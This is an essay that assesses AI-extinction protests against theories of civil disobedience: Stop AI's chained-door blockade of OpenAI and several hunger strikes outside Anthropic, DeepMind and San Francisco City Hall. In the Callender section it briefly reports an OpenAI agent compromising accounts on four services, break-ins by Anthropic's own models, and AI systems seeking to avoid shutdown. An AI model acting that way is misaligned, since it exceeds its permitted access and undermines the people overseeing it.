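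Candice Delmas argues in *A Duty to Resist* that the usual reasons for obeying the law can also create a duty to resist injustice. These reasons include fairness, support for just institutions, the obligations of membership and the duty to rescue people in danger. She defends some uncivil disobedience, which may be covert, evasive, violent or offensive. Crooked Timber's *A superb new book on the duty of resistance* agrees that much resistance has to be covert to work. These arguments do not make every uncivil act acceptable, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Civil Disobedience*, by Delmas and Brownlee, treats leaks, sabotage, riots and animal rescue as needing separate assessment.

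### Openness, nonviolence and punishment

The blockade did best on these points. The protesters locked the door in front of a crowd, hurt nobody and stayed until police came. Kaufmyn went to trial and served her time. She contested the charges, but Rawls allowed for that, and Delmas thinks accepting the consequences requires only submitting to arrest and prosecution. Kirchner missed a court hearing and then disappeared, so he did not meet even that standard, unless he had a good reason that nobody has made public.

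It also matters little that the protesters did not object to trespass law itself. Federal judges reject the necessity defense for indirect protest, in which people break a law other than the one they oppose, but Rawls gave trespass as an example of a law that people might break to make a point about something else. Brownlee adds that people who are not directly governed by the law or policy they dispute can engage only in this kind of civil disobedience. Rawls's worry about too many simultaneous protests did not apply, because hardly anyone else was blocking AI companies.

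Stop AI did less well on honesty. Rawls expected civil disobedience to come with fair notice, but Stop AI's invitation advertised a "legal protest". Critics of Rawls's requirement say that a warning lets the police prevent the protest. This is a fair reason to keep quiet about a blockade, but not to tell people that an event will be legal if the organizers already plan to bring a chain. Kirchner's announcement through the bullhorn at least let those present choose whether to join.

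### Whether the injustice was clear

The protest was advertised as being about Suchir Balaji's death, which Stop AI called a killing, contradicting the medical examiner's finding. In doing so, Stop AI failed at King's first step, collecting the facts. A group that wants the public to trust its judgment about extinction weakens its case by making an accusation it can't support.

Stop AI's larger complaint was that OpenAI is risking everyone's life. Few wrongs could be more serious, but Rawls also wanted the wrong to be clear, as it is when a state denies a minority the vote. He left most disputes about economic policy to ordinary politics because they depend on "theoretical and speculative beliefs" and on statistics that people interpret differently. Forecasts about superintelligence are at least as speculative as claims about tax policy.

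Philosophers had a similar argument about protests against nuclear weapons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Ronald Dworkin thought antinuclear civil disobedience was unjustifiable to the extent that it rested on a judgment about wise policy rather than a principle of justice. Robert Goodin replied that this distinction is arbitrary, and that people may also disobey to protect the common good.

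Protesters can try to answer Rawls's objection by appealing to consent. Forcing someone to play Russian roulette wrongs them even if the gun doesn't fire. Similarly, a few executives may have no right to expose billions of people to a chance of death without asking them. This is a better argument than insisting that catastrophe is certain, but it works only if the chance is substantial. Carmakers and power plants also expose people to small risks they never agreed to, and most of us tolerate this within legal limits.

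Whether a blockade is justified depends partly on the size of the risk, and experts disagree about that. Warnings by Altman and Amodei help the protesters' case, because a company can't easily dismiss a danger that its own chief executive has described. But some researchers think AI is very unlikely to cause human extinction.

Brownlee borrows a test from the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah for recognizing practices that future generations will condemn. Such practices have three features. The arguments against them are already well known, their supporters appeal to tradition or human nature instead of giving moral reasons, and those supporters avoid facts that would trouble them. AI development has the first feature but does not clearly have the other two. The companies publish warnings about their own products, and they give moral reasons for continuing, such as curing diseases or not leaving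 the technology to less careful rivals. Those reasons may be self-serving, but a protester still has to answer them.

### A private company acting lawfully

No law prohibited OpenAI from trying to build AGI. Rawls wrote mainly about protests against laws and government policies, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that other scholars accept private targets, including banks, health insurers and laboratories. The civil rights movement provides precedents. Many segregated lunch counters belonged to private businesses, and King scheduled the Birmingham campaign for the Easter shopping season so that merchants would lose sales.

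But those merchants were humiliating customers every day, and a store owner could end part of the wrong by taking down a sign. If OpenAI gave up AGI, its competitors could still build it. Stop AI's complaint is therefore largely about governments, which permit the work and could ban it everywhere. On this view, the protesters went to OpenAI's entrance to get the attention of voters and legislators. That fits Rawls's idea of an appeal to the majority, but it doesn't explain why they had to lock the door instead of standing beside it.

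### Whether lawful methods had run out

Rawls did not expect protesters to exhaust every lawful method, since they could always make another appeal. It is enough if past efforts have shown the majority to be "immovable or apathetic". That description does not fit California well in February 2025. The legislature had passed SB 1047 the previous summer, and although Newsom vetoed it, he signed a weaker law seven months after the blockade.

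Brownlee's standard is easier to meet. She compares slow lawful methods to throwing one bucket of water after another on a burning house, which may eventually put out the fire, but not before the house is gone. Kaufmyn, who saw a credible risk of extinction within one to three years, could argue that a law requiring companies to publish safety plans would also work too slowly, but someone who expects superintelligence in 30 years could not.

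But a blockade can be just as slow as lawful methods. Brownlee doesn't require a protest to succeed in order to be justified, and people in a desperate situation may reasonably try something with poor odds. Still, the failure of lawful methods is a reason to break the law only if breaking it offers some advantage over them.

King could point out that Alabama kept Black citizens from voting, whereas Stop AI's members were free to campaign and run for office, which makes blocking doors harder for them to justify. They might answer that AI endangers people with no say in American elections, including children and nearly everyone outside the United States, where about 96 percent of the world's population lives. That is a real gap in democratic control, but those people did not elect Stop AI to represent them.

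Brownlee offers a different defense. She would give minorities some leeway in how they take part in politics, because the powerful are heard much more easily. The AI industry's election spending makes her point plausible. But people worried about AI are not a small minority. Wiblin (2026), in *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, an article for the career advice organization 80,000 Hours, wrote that large majorities in the United States, Europe and Australia already think AI is advancing dangerously fast, though they don't treat it as a top priority. Wiblin also thinks politicians fear being blamed for a disaster they were warned about. If that is right, a new blockade would be harder to defend as a last resort than the one in 2025 was.

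### Persuasion and coercion

Protesters who chain a door shut are expressing an opinion, but they are also stopping people from going in. Rawls distinguished civil disobedience, which he said can warn people but "is not itself a threat", from "militant action and obstruction". Brownlee objects only to excessive coercion. She thinks restraint shows that protesters want to reason with people and realize they could be mistaken. The philosopher William Smith replied that protesters may hold back merely because it wins sympathy.

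King was more comfortable with pressure. He wanted a situation "so crisis-packed" that negotiation would follow, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his later call for "constructive coercive power". But King wanted talks with Birmingham's leaders, while Stop AI wanted OpenAI to give up its central project, which left much less to negotiate.

OpenAI's offices were closed on the day of the blockade, so the chain kept few people, if any, from their work. That harm was trivial compared with extinction, so the protest easily meets the proportionality part of Brownlee's parsimony condition. The need for the lock is doubtful, however, because police had offered the protesters a place on the sidewalk a few feet away.

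Stop AI's 2024 plan to return to OpenAI's gate after each arrest was more coercive, because a campaign like that could compel OpenAI to stop without persuading anyone.

Defenders of blockades face a dilemma. A symbolic blockade does little harm, but a rally could convey the same message. A blockade that stopped the work would be worth far more to someone who fears extinction, but it would let a small group decide for everyone else. Critics quoted in the encyclopedia call this political "blackmail". Delmas's approach leaves more room for obstruction, because people who rescue animals, for instance, act mainly to prevent suffering and only secondarily to make a point. But the chain at OpenAI didn't rescue anyone or delay the training of a model.

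### The argument from self-defense

Stop AI's side also presents the blockades as self-defense. At the group's press conference before Kaufmyn's trial, David Krueger, an AI researcher who founded the nonprofit Evitable, said that AI companies had "put a gun to all of our heads", according to Gazetteer SF. He urged people to take nonviolent direct action immediately.

If the comparison is sound, much of Rawls's theory is irrelevant. Someone with a gun to their head doesn't have to appeal to the majority's sense of justice or wait for a legislature. Miklosi, in *A Political Conception of Disobedience*, separates theories based on whether the authorities are legitimate from theories based on the criteria for defensive action. Under a defensive theory, the legality of OpenAI's work matters little.

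Self-defense requires good evidence of a threat and some prospect of averting it. The defender may use no more force than necessary, and only against those responsible. Blocking a door involves so little force that the amount is hardly a problem, though it could also shut out a cleaner who threatens nobody. The evidence requirement is harder to meet. A gunman's intention is usually obvious, whereas OpenAI's employees don't mean to kill anyone, and many believe they are making AI safer. The blockade also did nothing to remove the threat.

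Other groups can make the same argument. In the late 1980s, the American anti-abortion group Operation Rescue blocked the doors of clinics because its members believed doctors were killing children inside. Rawls held that if one minority may disobey the law, so may any other in relevantly similar circumstances. Anyone who defends Stop AI but condemns Operation Rescue therefore needs a reason beyond the protesters' sincerity and the scale of the harm they feared. One possible reason is that the clinic blockades kept patients from medical care. Another is that the case for AI risk is stronger, but that depends on the disputed evidence.

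Taken literally, the comparison with a gun also justifies too much. Most people think you may hit a gunman, or do worse, to save your life. Krueger asked only for nonviolent action, but that restriction needs a separate justification because it doesn't follow from the comparison.

### The expected-value argument

To find an expected value, multiply the size of an outcome by its probability. About eight billion people are alive today. If a blockade lowers the chance that AI kills all of them by one in a billion, it saves eight lives in expectation:

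8,000,000,000 × 1/1,000,000,000 = 8

A blockade does little harm by comparison. It takes up some police time, inconveniences the company and puts a willing volunteer in jail for a week. If the total risk of extinction is 10 percent, the blockade needs to remove only one hundred-millionth of that risk.

A blockade might put off potential supporters, make legislators wary of AI safety groups, or slow a fairly careful company while a reckless one catches up. If it raises the risk that AI kills everyone by one in a billion, that amounts to eight deaths in expectation. Nobody can measure an effect that small, or tell whether a blockade raises or lowers the risk.

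Suppose a blockade has a 60 percent chance of lowering the risk by one in a billion and a 40 percent chance of raising it by the same amount. With eight billion lives at stake, it saves 8 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 1.6 lives in expectation. With the odds reversed, it causes 1.6 deaths in expectation. If the possible harm is twice as large as the possible benefit, even a blockade with a 60 percent chance of helping has an expected effect of 8 × (0.6 − 2 × 0.4) = −1.6 lives. The number of lives at stake makes the expected effect large, but whether it is good or bad depends on how the public, politicians and the company react.

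The blockade also has to do better than the alternatives. If a rally on the sidewalk would have lowered the risk by 0.9 in a billion, and locking the door lowered it by one in a billion, then choosing the blockade over the rally saved 0.8 lives in expectation rather than eight.

A worse problem is that the calculation doesn't distinguish between peaceful and violent acts. If killing one person lowered the risk of extinction by one in a billion, it would save a net seven lives in expectation. Defenders of nonviolence can reply that a killing would discredit the movement and raise the risk. They are probably right, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Karuna Mantena's argument that Gandhi and King also rejected violence for practical reasons. But someone who predicts otherwise could use the same calculation to justify murder.

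People who defend blockades by expected value therefore need a separate moral limit if they want to rule out violence. The obvious one is that nobody may injure or kill an innocent person for the benefit of others, even if the expected benefits outweigh the harm. Some philosophers make an exception for preventing a catastrophe, but these protesters expect a catastrophe, so the exception could permit the violence that the limit is meant to rule out. The limit has to hold even for someone who feels sure that disaster is coming, because people have often been sincerely sure of such things and wrong, and their victims had no chance to check the reasoning. Within that limit, protesters can still use expected value to choose among peaceful acts.

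### Why so few people who fear extinction block doors

Members of the protest movement have argued for years about whether blockades can be justified. Much of the debate takes place on the online forum of effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. In *Alistair's Shortform*, Alistair asked there why people weren't using direct action, including civil disobedience, to pause AI. *The case for civil disobedience for the AI movement* argued that petitions and open letters might not be enough, and that campaigners would have to consider civil disobedience if the threat looked more likely. It drew on experience in the climate movement but warned against simply copying another movement's methods.

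AI safety advocates may avoid blockades out of habit and concern for their reputation. They have traditionally worked with companies, research centers and think tanks, and UnHerd reported that they were cautious about campaigning partly because they wanted to be taken seriously. Williams (2026) is harsher, arguing in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that effective altruists are too entangled with the industry to stop it and too willing to let AI inherit the future. Such ties could well discourage people from confronting a friend's employer or their own, but they don't explain why PauseAI, which has protested against AI companies since 2023, also rejects blockades.

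Gates (2026), who founded a grassroots group, wrote in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* that the time left to slow AI is probably short and that too few people are acting. Gates thinks donors have badly neglected grassroots groups and that the lack of money makes these groups hesitant. More money would pay for organizers, legal help and publicity, although sitting in front of a door costs very little.

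Many people doubt that drastic protests work. A critic in the forum discussion *Hunger strike in front of Anthropic by one guy concerned* argued that the protester had no way to coerce the company and would mostly get attention from people who already agreed. Both points apply equally to blockading a closed office.

Pho describes a gap between the movement's warnings and its actions, which raises the question of whether its members believe what they say. Thomas Hill suggested that Thomas More could still have been sincere if he had successfully hidden his opposition to Henry VIII. Brownlee answered that a man who stays silent to protect his family is more committed to his family than to his belief. Most AI researchers who give high estimates of the risk have published them, so they have at least spoken up. Brownlee's conditions for sincerity don't require anyone to break the law. A person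 can, without contradiction, think there is a 25 percent chance of extinction and refuse to join a blockade because it seems likely to do more harm than good.

Doubts about blockades can't explain why so few people worried about AI joined lawful protests. PauseAI's early protests in Brussels and London were tiny, although nobody there had to risk arrest. Free riding may be part of the reason, because each extra protester gives up an afternoon but makes little difference to the danger from AI. People who join a blockade risk more, since they could lose a job or a visa if arrested, while any benefit is spread over eight billion people.

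## The hunger strikes outside Anthropic and Google DeepMind

A hunger strike needs only one person and doesn't have to break any law, so it is open to people unwilling to chain a door shut. Guido Reichstadter, the first person to hold one against an AI company, had previously gone on hunger strike and had also chained a door shut. At least six people have fasted publicly over AI since September 2025. They gave up food, but not water, electrolytes or vitamins. No company or government is known to have granted a demand while any of them was fasting.

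### Guido Reichstadter at Anthropic, September 2025

Reichstadter was 45 when he began fasting outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters. He had owned a jewelry business in Florida and put a 20-year career on hold in 2022 to move to San Francisco and warn people about AI, according to Zhou's *Man Goes on Hunger Strike in San Francisco* (2025). In April 2022 he had gone without food for about two weeks to press the mayor of Miami-Dade County to declare a climate emergency. He told a reporter for Business Insider's *The threat of 'superhuman' AI has sparked hunger strikes* (2025) that he felt he could have kept going.

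He ate his last meal, chicken and pasta, on the evening of August 31, 2025, and set up outside the building the next day, according to The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London*. UnHerd describes a folding chair near an entrance and a chalkboard on which he had written "Hunger Strike Day 1". He counted September 1 as the first day. Press counts of the fast's length differ by a day or two, partly because some reporters counted from the meal and others from his arrival.

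That day he left a letter with the security guard in the lobby, asking Dario Amodei to stop developing frontier AI, to do everything he could to end the race between companies, and to meet him. Two days later he appealed on X to Anthropic's managers, directors and employees, also asking them to repair the harm the company had already done. He also wanted Anthropic to use its resources to promote international negotiations, and he wanted Amodei to explain what gave him the right to risk other people's lives.

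The main demand would have required Anthropic to give up its central business, but Reichstadter asked for much less to end his fast. He told The San Francisco Standard that he would continue until Amodei agreed to see him. "My goal is to either stop work, or receive an explanation," he told Wilkins on the ninth day, in an interview for *Anti-AGI Protester Now on Day Nine of Hunger Strike*. Amodei could have given him an explanation in an afternoon without changing anything at the company.

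Davis (2026) reports in *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening* that Reichstadter stopped after 30 days, around the end of September. It is unclear why he chose that day. There is no sign that Amodei granted even his smaller request, a meeting. He did better at his other aim, "to get the word out". Three more people had started fasts within two weeks of his first day on the street.

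#### Life on the sidewalk

Reichstadter spent the days beside his signs, changing the number on the chalkboard and talking to people who stopped. By the eighth day he was sitting hunched in a wheeled walker with a seat, according to Briefly's *At $183B San Francisco tech company, man's hunger strike enters second week*. He was drinking bottled water that a construction worker in Anthropic's building had given him. The next day he said he was "holding up okay". Wilkins noted that by then he had reached ketosis, the stage at which a body without food burns fat for energy.

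In *Day 16 hunger strike Guido Reichstader interviewed*, he said he had talked to hundreds or even thousands of people on the street, and that many immediately agreed that AI would "end up killing us all". People who stop to talk to a man on hunger strike are hardly a fair sample of San Francisco, but their reaction may have encouraged him.

One visitor, 71-year-old activist Phoebe Thomas Sorgen, sat with him on September 12 and considered starting her own fast. She had met him about three months earlier at a protest against the Trump administration's immigration policies. Her concerns about AI included jobs, privacy and the energy that data centers use.

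The next morning Reichstadter took a video call from Denys Sheremet, who was fasting in London, and advised him on what to take. He also told Sheremet the biblical story in which Abraham persuades God to spare Sodom if ten righteous people live there. "Let's see if there are 10 people of integrity at Anthropic," he said.

He still supported more confrontational tactics. While fasting and awaiting trial over the blockades of OpenAI, he urged people to go and lock AI companies' doors. UnHerd reported that he left Stop AI in August, before the fast began, but in the interview on day 16 he was still explaining the group's founding principle and recommending its website.

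### Michaël Trazzi and Denys Sheremet at Google DeepMind, September 2025

Trazzi began his fast outside Google DeepMind's London headquarters on September 5. He was 29 and came from Saint-Cloud, near Paris. He had studied computer science and AI, then worked on AI safety at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, which closed in 2024. By 2025 he was making films and short videos about AI policy.

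Trazzi announced that he was striking in support of Reichstadter, although Reichstadter said the two had not coordinated their protests beforehand. In *I'm on a hunger strike outside DeepMind's office in London*, Trazzi (2025) explained that he did not think existing models could cause catastrophic damage by themselves. He feared recursive self-improvement without human oversight, and thought it more likely than not that companies would reach that stage before 2030. He wanted to act in line with that belief.

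#### A promise about development or about release

Trazzi described his demand in two ways. In his opening statement, he asked Demis Hassabis to say publicly that DeepMind would halt developing frontier models if all the other major AI companies agreed to do the same. Remmelt (2025) reposted the statement the next day in *Hunger strike #2, this time in front of DeepMind*. In his interviews with Business Insider, Trazzi asked Hassabis to promise not to release any more frontier models if the other companies stopped too.

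A company that kept only the second promise could still train larger models and use them internally, including for AI research, which was the danger that worried Trazzi most. The wording in his opening statement therefore suits his argument better. Compliance with it would be harder to check, though, because outsiders may not know what a company is training, whereas releases are public.

Both versions of Trazzi's demand were conditional, like the promise his "Stop the AI Race" marchers later called for. Both also asked less of DeepMind than Reichstadter had asked of Anthropic. Trazzi hoped that chief executives could coordinate a pause once enough of them had made such a statement in public.

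#### How the London fasts ended

Sheremet, a student, flew in from Amsterdam and joined Trazzi around September 7. Trazzi later said that employees of Google, DeepMind, Meta and Sony had offered support on the street. He acknowledged the health risks of fasting and said that medics at King's Cross were willing to help in an emergency.

On Thursday, September 11, the seventh day of his fast, Trazzi announced on X that he was stopping. He had fainted, and two doctors had advised him to eat. The next day, Reichstadter was expecting a call with him but instead told a visiting reporter that Trazzi had suspended his strike. Some accounts are vague about when Trazzi stopped, but his post establishes the date.

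Sheremet carried on for almost two more weeks. He ended his fast on September 23, after 16 days on water and electrolytes, according to ThePrint's *An IIT & Berkeley graduate is fasting to stop AI takeover*. Hassabis had not made the promise by then, but Sheremet had reportedly planned from the start to fast for one to three weeks, so he may have finished what he set out to do.

Trazzi still thought the protest had been worthwhile, and in January 2026 he released a 22-minute documentary about it. In *The Hunger Strike To Stop The AI Race*, Trazzi (2026) offered the film as his answer to Mikhail Samin, who had argued that the fasts would not work.

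### Samuel Shadrach in Bengaluru, September 2025

Shadrach, a 24-year-old from Bengaluru, India, started fasting around September 11 and streamed the fast on YouTube. He had graduated from the engineering university IIT Delhi and completed an AI safety program at the University of California, Berkeley. He wrote that he would have fasted outside an AI company's office if someone had solved his visa problems and given him $20,000.

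He wanted the United States and China to sign a treaty pausing AI research. He was open about seeking attention for both his channel and the risk of extinction. He also worried that a handful of AI executives could rule the world if they managed to control superintelligence.

In *Day 8 hunger strike protest against superintelligent AI*, Shadrach committed to fasting for at least 18 days and said he would not fast to death. He said he might consider it if he thought superintelligence was more likely than not to arrive within a year. He was consuming water, electrolytes and magnesium supplements.

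ThePrint profiled him on the 13th day, when the comments on his channel were mostly about his health. One viewer told him the fast wasn't working and he should find another way. By that Friday he was posting that a lack of nutrients was "probably wrecking me". The press did not report whether he reached 18 days.

### Reichstadter at City Hall, September 2026

Reichstadter fasted over AI again in September 2026, this time at San Francisco City Hall. A fast there pressures elected officials, who could try to restrict AI companies without the companies' consent. Wynd Kaufmyn told Gazetteer SF that Reichstadter's former colleagues at Stop AI, who were also turning to the city's legislators, had already demonstrated outside the building.

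The City Hall fast seems to have left less of an impression than the one at Anthropic. That November, Davis and TechSpot mentioned only the earlier hunger strikes held outside the companies' offices in 2025.

### Elliot Callender at Anthropic, from November 2026

Callender started posting daily updates from outside Anthropic's headquarters on November 23, 2026. He had protested there and at OpenAI earlier in the year. His slogan was "stop doing RSI" (recursive self-improvement), and one of his signs spelled out the initials as "Really Stupid Idea".

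A second protester, Sky Parker, joined Callender the next day for a planned four-day fast. On Thanksgiving, Callender's fourth day, several other people sat with him at a table set with empty plates. He also asked Californians to call Governor Newsom's office and push for a special legislative session on recursive self-improvement.

#### The eight conditions

TechSpot set out the conditions, any one of which would end the fast:

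- Anthropic puts a warning headed "AI might kill everyone" on every one of its products.
- Anthropic halts all AI research, development and training, and puts at least 80% of its cash and revenue into lobbying for a bilateral treaty.
- Governments ratify a treaty that halts further AI research, development and training.
- California or the federal government uses executive powers to halt recursive self-improvement within the United States.
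- Callender decides that he could spend his time better on something else, such as finding ways to improve human cognition.
- Someone produces a credible new framework for understanding how agents make decisions.
- Civil infrastructure collapses for more than 72 hours.
- His health deteriorates past limits he has set for himself.

Only the first four of the eight are demands. The other four are circumstances in which he would give up or change course, and no company or official could reasonably respond to them. Anthropic could meet only two of the eight by itself, and meeting the second would end its business.

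The list of conditions also omits the demand on Callender's sign, that Anthropic stop work on recursive self-improvement. Anthropic could have done that and kept training ordinary models without meeting any of the conditions. Callender might well have gone home anyway, but nothing on the list indicates that he would.

The warning is therefore the one condition Anthropic could plausibly accept. Besides repeating the headline, Callender wanted it to explain why AI systems with very different goals might all find it useful to acquire resources or avoid being shut down, which researchers call instrumental convergence. It would also tell users how long researchers have discussed the risk of extinction, and describe an incident in which an OpenAI agent compromised accounts on four services, including Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Anthropic might have objected to describing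 a rival's accident on its own products, but its securities filing described break-ins by its own models that would have served the same purpose.

#### Day ten

Callender said that he could go 40 days or more without food. In *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ*, Ferreira (2026) quotes him as saying it would be "bad press for Anthropic" if he had to. According to a secondhand report in InternetUA's *Активіст третій день голодує біля Anthropic, вимагаючи попередити про ризики ШІ* (2026), he also said that he had spoken with several Anthropic employees, and with people he believed were connected to the venture capital firm a16z, and that they were sympathetic, though they may not have agreed with him.

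On December 2, Pho reported that Callender was on the tenth day of his fast. That is the latest published count, and no later report describes the fast ending.

### Meetings, promises and warnings

Reichstadter asked for a conversation, Trazzi for a public promise and Callender for a warning. A company could have granted each request quickly, and outsiders could easily have told whether it had.

The conversation would have been the easiest demand for Anthropic to meet, but it would not have committed the company to anything. Reichstadter wanted to hear Amodei justify the work, and Amodei could have done that and then continued the work. The meeting might have changed Amodei's mind, although he already knew the arguments about extinction and had made some of them himself.

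Anthropic had already told prospective investors that AI could pose existential risks. Callender was asking it to tell its customers too, in blunter language, which would have reached far more people. Some customers might have switched to a competitor whose products carried no warning. Callender also planned to take the demand to OpenAI, and if both companies agreed, that disadvantage would shrink, though both could keep training models just as fast.

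Of the three requests, only Trazzi's could have slowed AI development directly. But the promise he wanted from Hassabis would have taken effect only once every other major company had joined, and no one was on hunger strike outside OpenAI, Meta or xAI to ask them to join.

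## Whether a hunger strike suits a cause about future risk

The AI hunger strikers may have won no concessions because there were so few of them, or because the tactic is poorly suited to a danger that nobody can see yet and that no single company controls.

### How a hunger strike puts pressure on its target

Going without food for weeks is painful and dangerous, so people who do it probably believe in their cause. A hunger strike also shames whoever bystanders hold responsible for the striker's condition. If the striker is willing to die, the strike sets a deadline, because the target must eventually give in or let the striker starve. *Hunger Strikes*, an encyclopedia article, describes the tactic as replacing abstract rules with "an impending crisis of life or death".

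Fasting to shame someone is a very old tactic. In early Ireland, people fasted on the doorsteps of those who had wronged them. If a creditor died this way, the debtor was responsible for the death, according to Waging Nonviolence's *Rules for (hunger-striking) radicals* (2013). India had a similar custom called dharna, which people typically used to collect debts (History News Network, 2006). The creditor wanted something specific that the debtor could provide.

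Most of the AI hunger strikers set limits on how long they would fast or how ill they would become, so companies did not face the deadline that a striker's approaching death would create. These limits protect the striker, but they let a company wait out the fast. The striker can then put pressure on the company only by showing sincerity and by shaming it.

### What researchers have found

Scanlan, Cooper Stoll and Lumm (2008), in *Starving for change*, studied hunger strikes from 1906 to 2004 using reports in the New York Times, The Economist and Keesing's, a digest of world news. Most were small and brief, and the researchers judged them relatively successful against governments. Nearly 76 percent of strikers got at least some of what they wanted and 6 percent died, according to a magazine article quoted in Ohio University's *The Atlantic Quotes Scanlan on Guantanamo Bay Hunger Strike* (2013).

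The success rate in prisons was lower, at 48.6 percent. Delmas (2023), in *The Right to Hunger Strike*, got that figure from Scanlan and reports that 31.9 percent of the strikes took place in prison. The magazine article put the share at nearly 70 percent, which doesn't fit the other numbers. If 70 percent of strikes had been in prison, even a perfect record everywhere else would have brought the overall success rate to only 64 percent:

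0.70 × 48.6 + 0.30 × 100 ≈ 64

Delmas's figure does fit. It implies that hunger strikes outside prison succeeded about 88 percent of the time, assuming that the published percentages all describe the same set of strikes:

(75.5 − 0.319 × 48.6) / 0.681 ≈ 88

Someone fasting on a San Francisco sidewalk should not expect odds like that, because international newspapers report only some hunger strikes and probably miss most of those that end quickly and achieve nothing. *Characteristics of Inmates Who Initiate Hunger Strikes* (Reeves, Tamburello and colleagues, 2017) identified 292 hunger strikes in less than 11 years of medical records from one American state's prisons. Of these, 71 percent lasted three days or less.

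Suppose 20 out of 100 hunger strikes win something, and newspapers report 15 of those 20 but only 5 of the 80 failures. A researcher who relied on the newspapers would find a success rate of 75 percent instead of the true 20 percent.

The definition of success is also broad. A striker who demanded a new law and got a meeting with a minister might count as having won something. People may also choose to fast when they already expect the other side to give way, or while lawyers, voters and foreign governments are pressing for the same thing. A high success rate therefore doesn't show how often the fast caused the success.

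*Achieving justice by starvation*, a University of Bergen thesis that also used media reports, found that coalition governments were more willing to make concessions and that strikers had slightly better chances outside democracies. It also found that states learn from earlier hunger strikes how to avoid deaths. The vast majority of the strikes Scanlan studied targeted governments, so this research offers little evidence about companies. But Scanlan observed that hunger strikes work best when there is an obvious solution and when bystanders join in, and both observations probably apply to companies too.

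### British suffragettes, 1909 to 1914

In July 1909 the artist Marion Wallace Dunlop was in London's Holloway Prison for stenciling a passage from the Bill of Rights on a wall in Parliament. She stopped eating because the authorities refused to treat her as a political prisoner, and they released her after 91 hours. Other suffragettes soon copied her. Gandhi heard her speak after her release, according to the University at Buffalo (2020), and Irish republicans took up the tactic after the 1916 Easter Rising.

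The government responded that autumn by having prison staff force-feed the women, which made them more famous. "The force-feeding was as shocking as the starving," the foreign policy scholar Walter Russell Mead told History News Network. In 1913 Parliament passed a law that critics called the Cat and Mouse Act. Prisons released hunger strikers who became ill and took them back once they had recovered. This made a woman less likely to die in custody, and so weakened the deadline her strike set for the government.

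Many British women over 30 got the vote in 1918. The main militant group had suspended its campaign more than three years earlier because of the First World War, so it is hard to say how much the hunger strikes contributed. The strikes' effect on the prisons is much clearer, since the authorities changed how they treated the imprisoned women several times in five years.

### Irish republican prisoners, 1981

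Republican prisoners at the Maze Prison near Belfast had five demands, including the right to wear their own clothes, refuse prison work and have one visit, one letter and one parcel a week. Bobby Sands stopped eating on March 1, 1981, and others joined at intervals to make the strike last longer. When a local member of Parliament died, Sands stood for the seat and won it with 51 percent of the vote, according to Statista's *The Troubles*. He died 26 days later, and nine more men had died by August 20.

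Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher refused to grant the prisoners political status. The strike ended in October, after relatives had begun asking doctors to save men who had lost consciousness. Within days the government let prisoners wear their own clothes, and it later granted most of the other demands in practice. Waging Nonviolence reports that recruitment to the Irish Republican Army, which was fighting an armed campaign against British rule, rose after the deaths.

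Sands had far more support than anyone who has fasted over AI. Committees inside the prison organized the protest and kept in touch with paramilitary groups outside, and supporters marched in European and American cities, according to the Global Nonviolent Action Database. Over 30,000 people voted for him. Even so, ten men died before the government changed its rule on prisoners' clothing.

### Climate activists in Germany, 2021 and 2024

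The German climate strikers are a closer comparison, because they were free to go home and were protesting a danger that lies mostly in the future. On August 30, 2021, a group of young people calling themselves the Last Generation began a hunger strike near parliament in Berlin. They wanted a public meeting with the three leading candidates for chancellor before the election on September 26.

The candidates offered a private meeting after the election if the strikers started eating at once. Euronews (2021) reported that the group refused and called the offer the "opposite" of what it had demanded. One striker, 19-year-old Lina Eichler, collapsed on the 20th day and went to hospital.

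Most of the group ended their hunger strike, but Henning Jeschke and Lea Bonasera continued, and the day before the election they began refusing liquids too. Within hours Olaf Scholz, the Social Democratic candidate, agreed to meet them in public after the vote, saying that saving lives came first (AP's *German climate activists end hunger strike ahead of election*). They had wanted him to declare a climate emergency, but they settled for the meeting.

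Olaf Scholz met the hunger strikers on November 12. Jeschke called for action on food waste and a drastic reform of agriculture by 2030, and threatened to bring the country "to a standstill" with civil disobedience, according to DW's *Germany's Olaf Scholz meets climate hunger strikers* (2021). The strike had led to a conversation but not to the policies the strikers wanted, and the Last Generation began blocking roads two months later.

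A second campaign, "Starve until you are honest", began in Berlin in March 2024. Its supporters wanted Scholz, by then chancellor, to be more honest about the climate catastrophe. Eight people took part over the following weeks, and Scholz asked them to stop. In June, one man ended his fast after 92 days, according to The Local's *German man ends 92 day hunger strike for climate* (2024). The campaigners said Scholz's climate policy had not changed, and they criticized the media (Table.Media's *Radical protest* (2024)).

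The statement required Scholz to endorse the campaigners' view of the climate and, by implication, admit that he had been dishonest. In 2021, by contrast, he could agree to a meeting without conceding anything about the climate, and he was hours away from an election. Amodei faced no election when Reichstadter asked him for a meeting.

### How well the tactic fits AI

A prison controls its inmates' lives and has a duty to look after them, so people readily blame it when an inmate starves. Anthropic has no such power over a hunger striker on the sidewalk, who can leave at any time. Many people would blame the striker, not the company, for any harm that resulted.

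Hunger strikers can succeed outside prison, though. Four Stanford students fasted over some university workers' wages, and on the ninth day the administration extended its living-wage policy to all contracted employees, including those who worked less than 30 hours a week (Inside Higher Ed's *A Hunger Strike Epidemic?*). But the students belonged to the university, which could settle the whole complaint by paying workers more.

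A bigger difficulty is that hunger doesn't illustrate the danger from AI. Suffragettes were among the people denied the vote, and force-feeding let the public see how the state treated them. Passersby can see that Callender is hungry, but they can't learn from this whether a future AI system would escape human control. If one did, Amodei would be in as much danger as Callender. Amodei has also warned of that danger, which makes it harder to portray him as indifferent to it.

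Opponents of nuclear weapons had a similar problem. In 1983 some of them held a "Fast for Life" against the arms race. *Prayer or protest?* (Harvey, 2015) describes how religious pacifists tried to embody a spiritual challenge to government policy. In November 1983 the United States began deploying new nuclear missiles in Western Europe. The public already knew what nuclear weapons could do, but people who fast over AI also have to persuade others that the threat exists.

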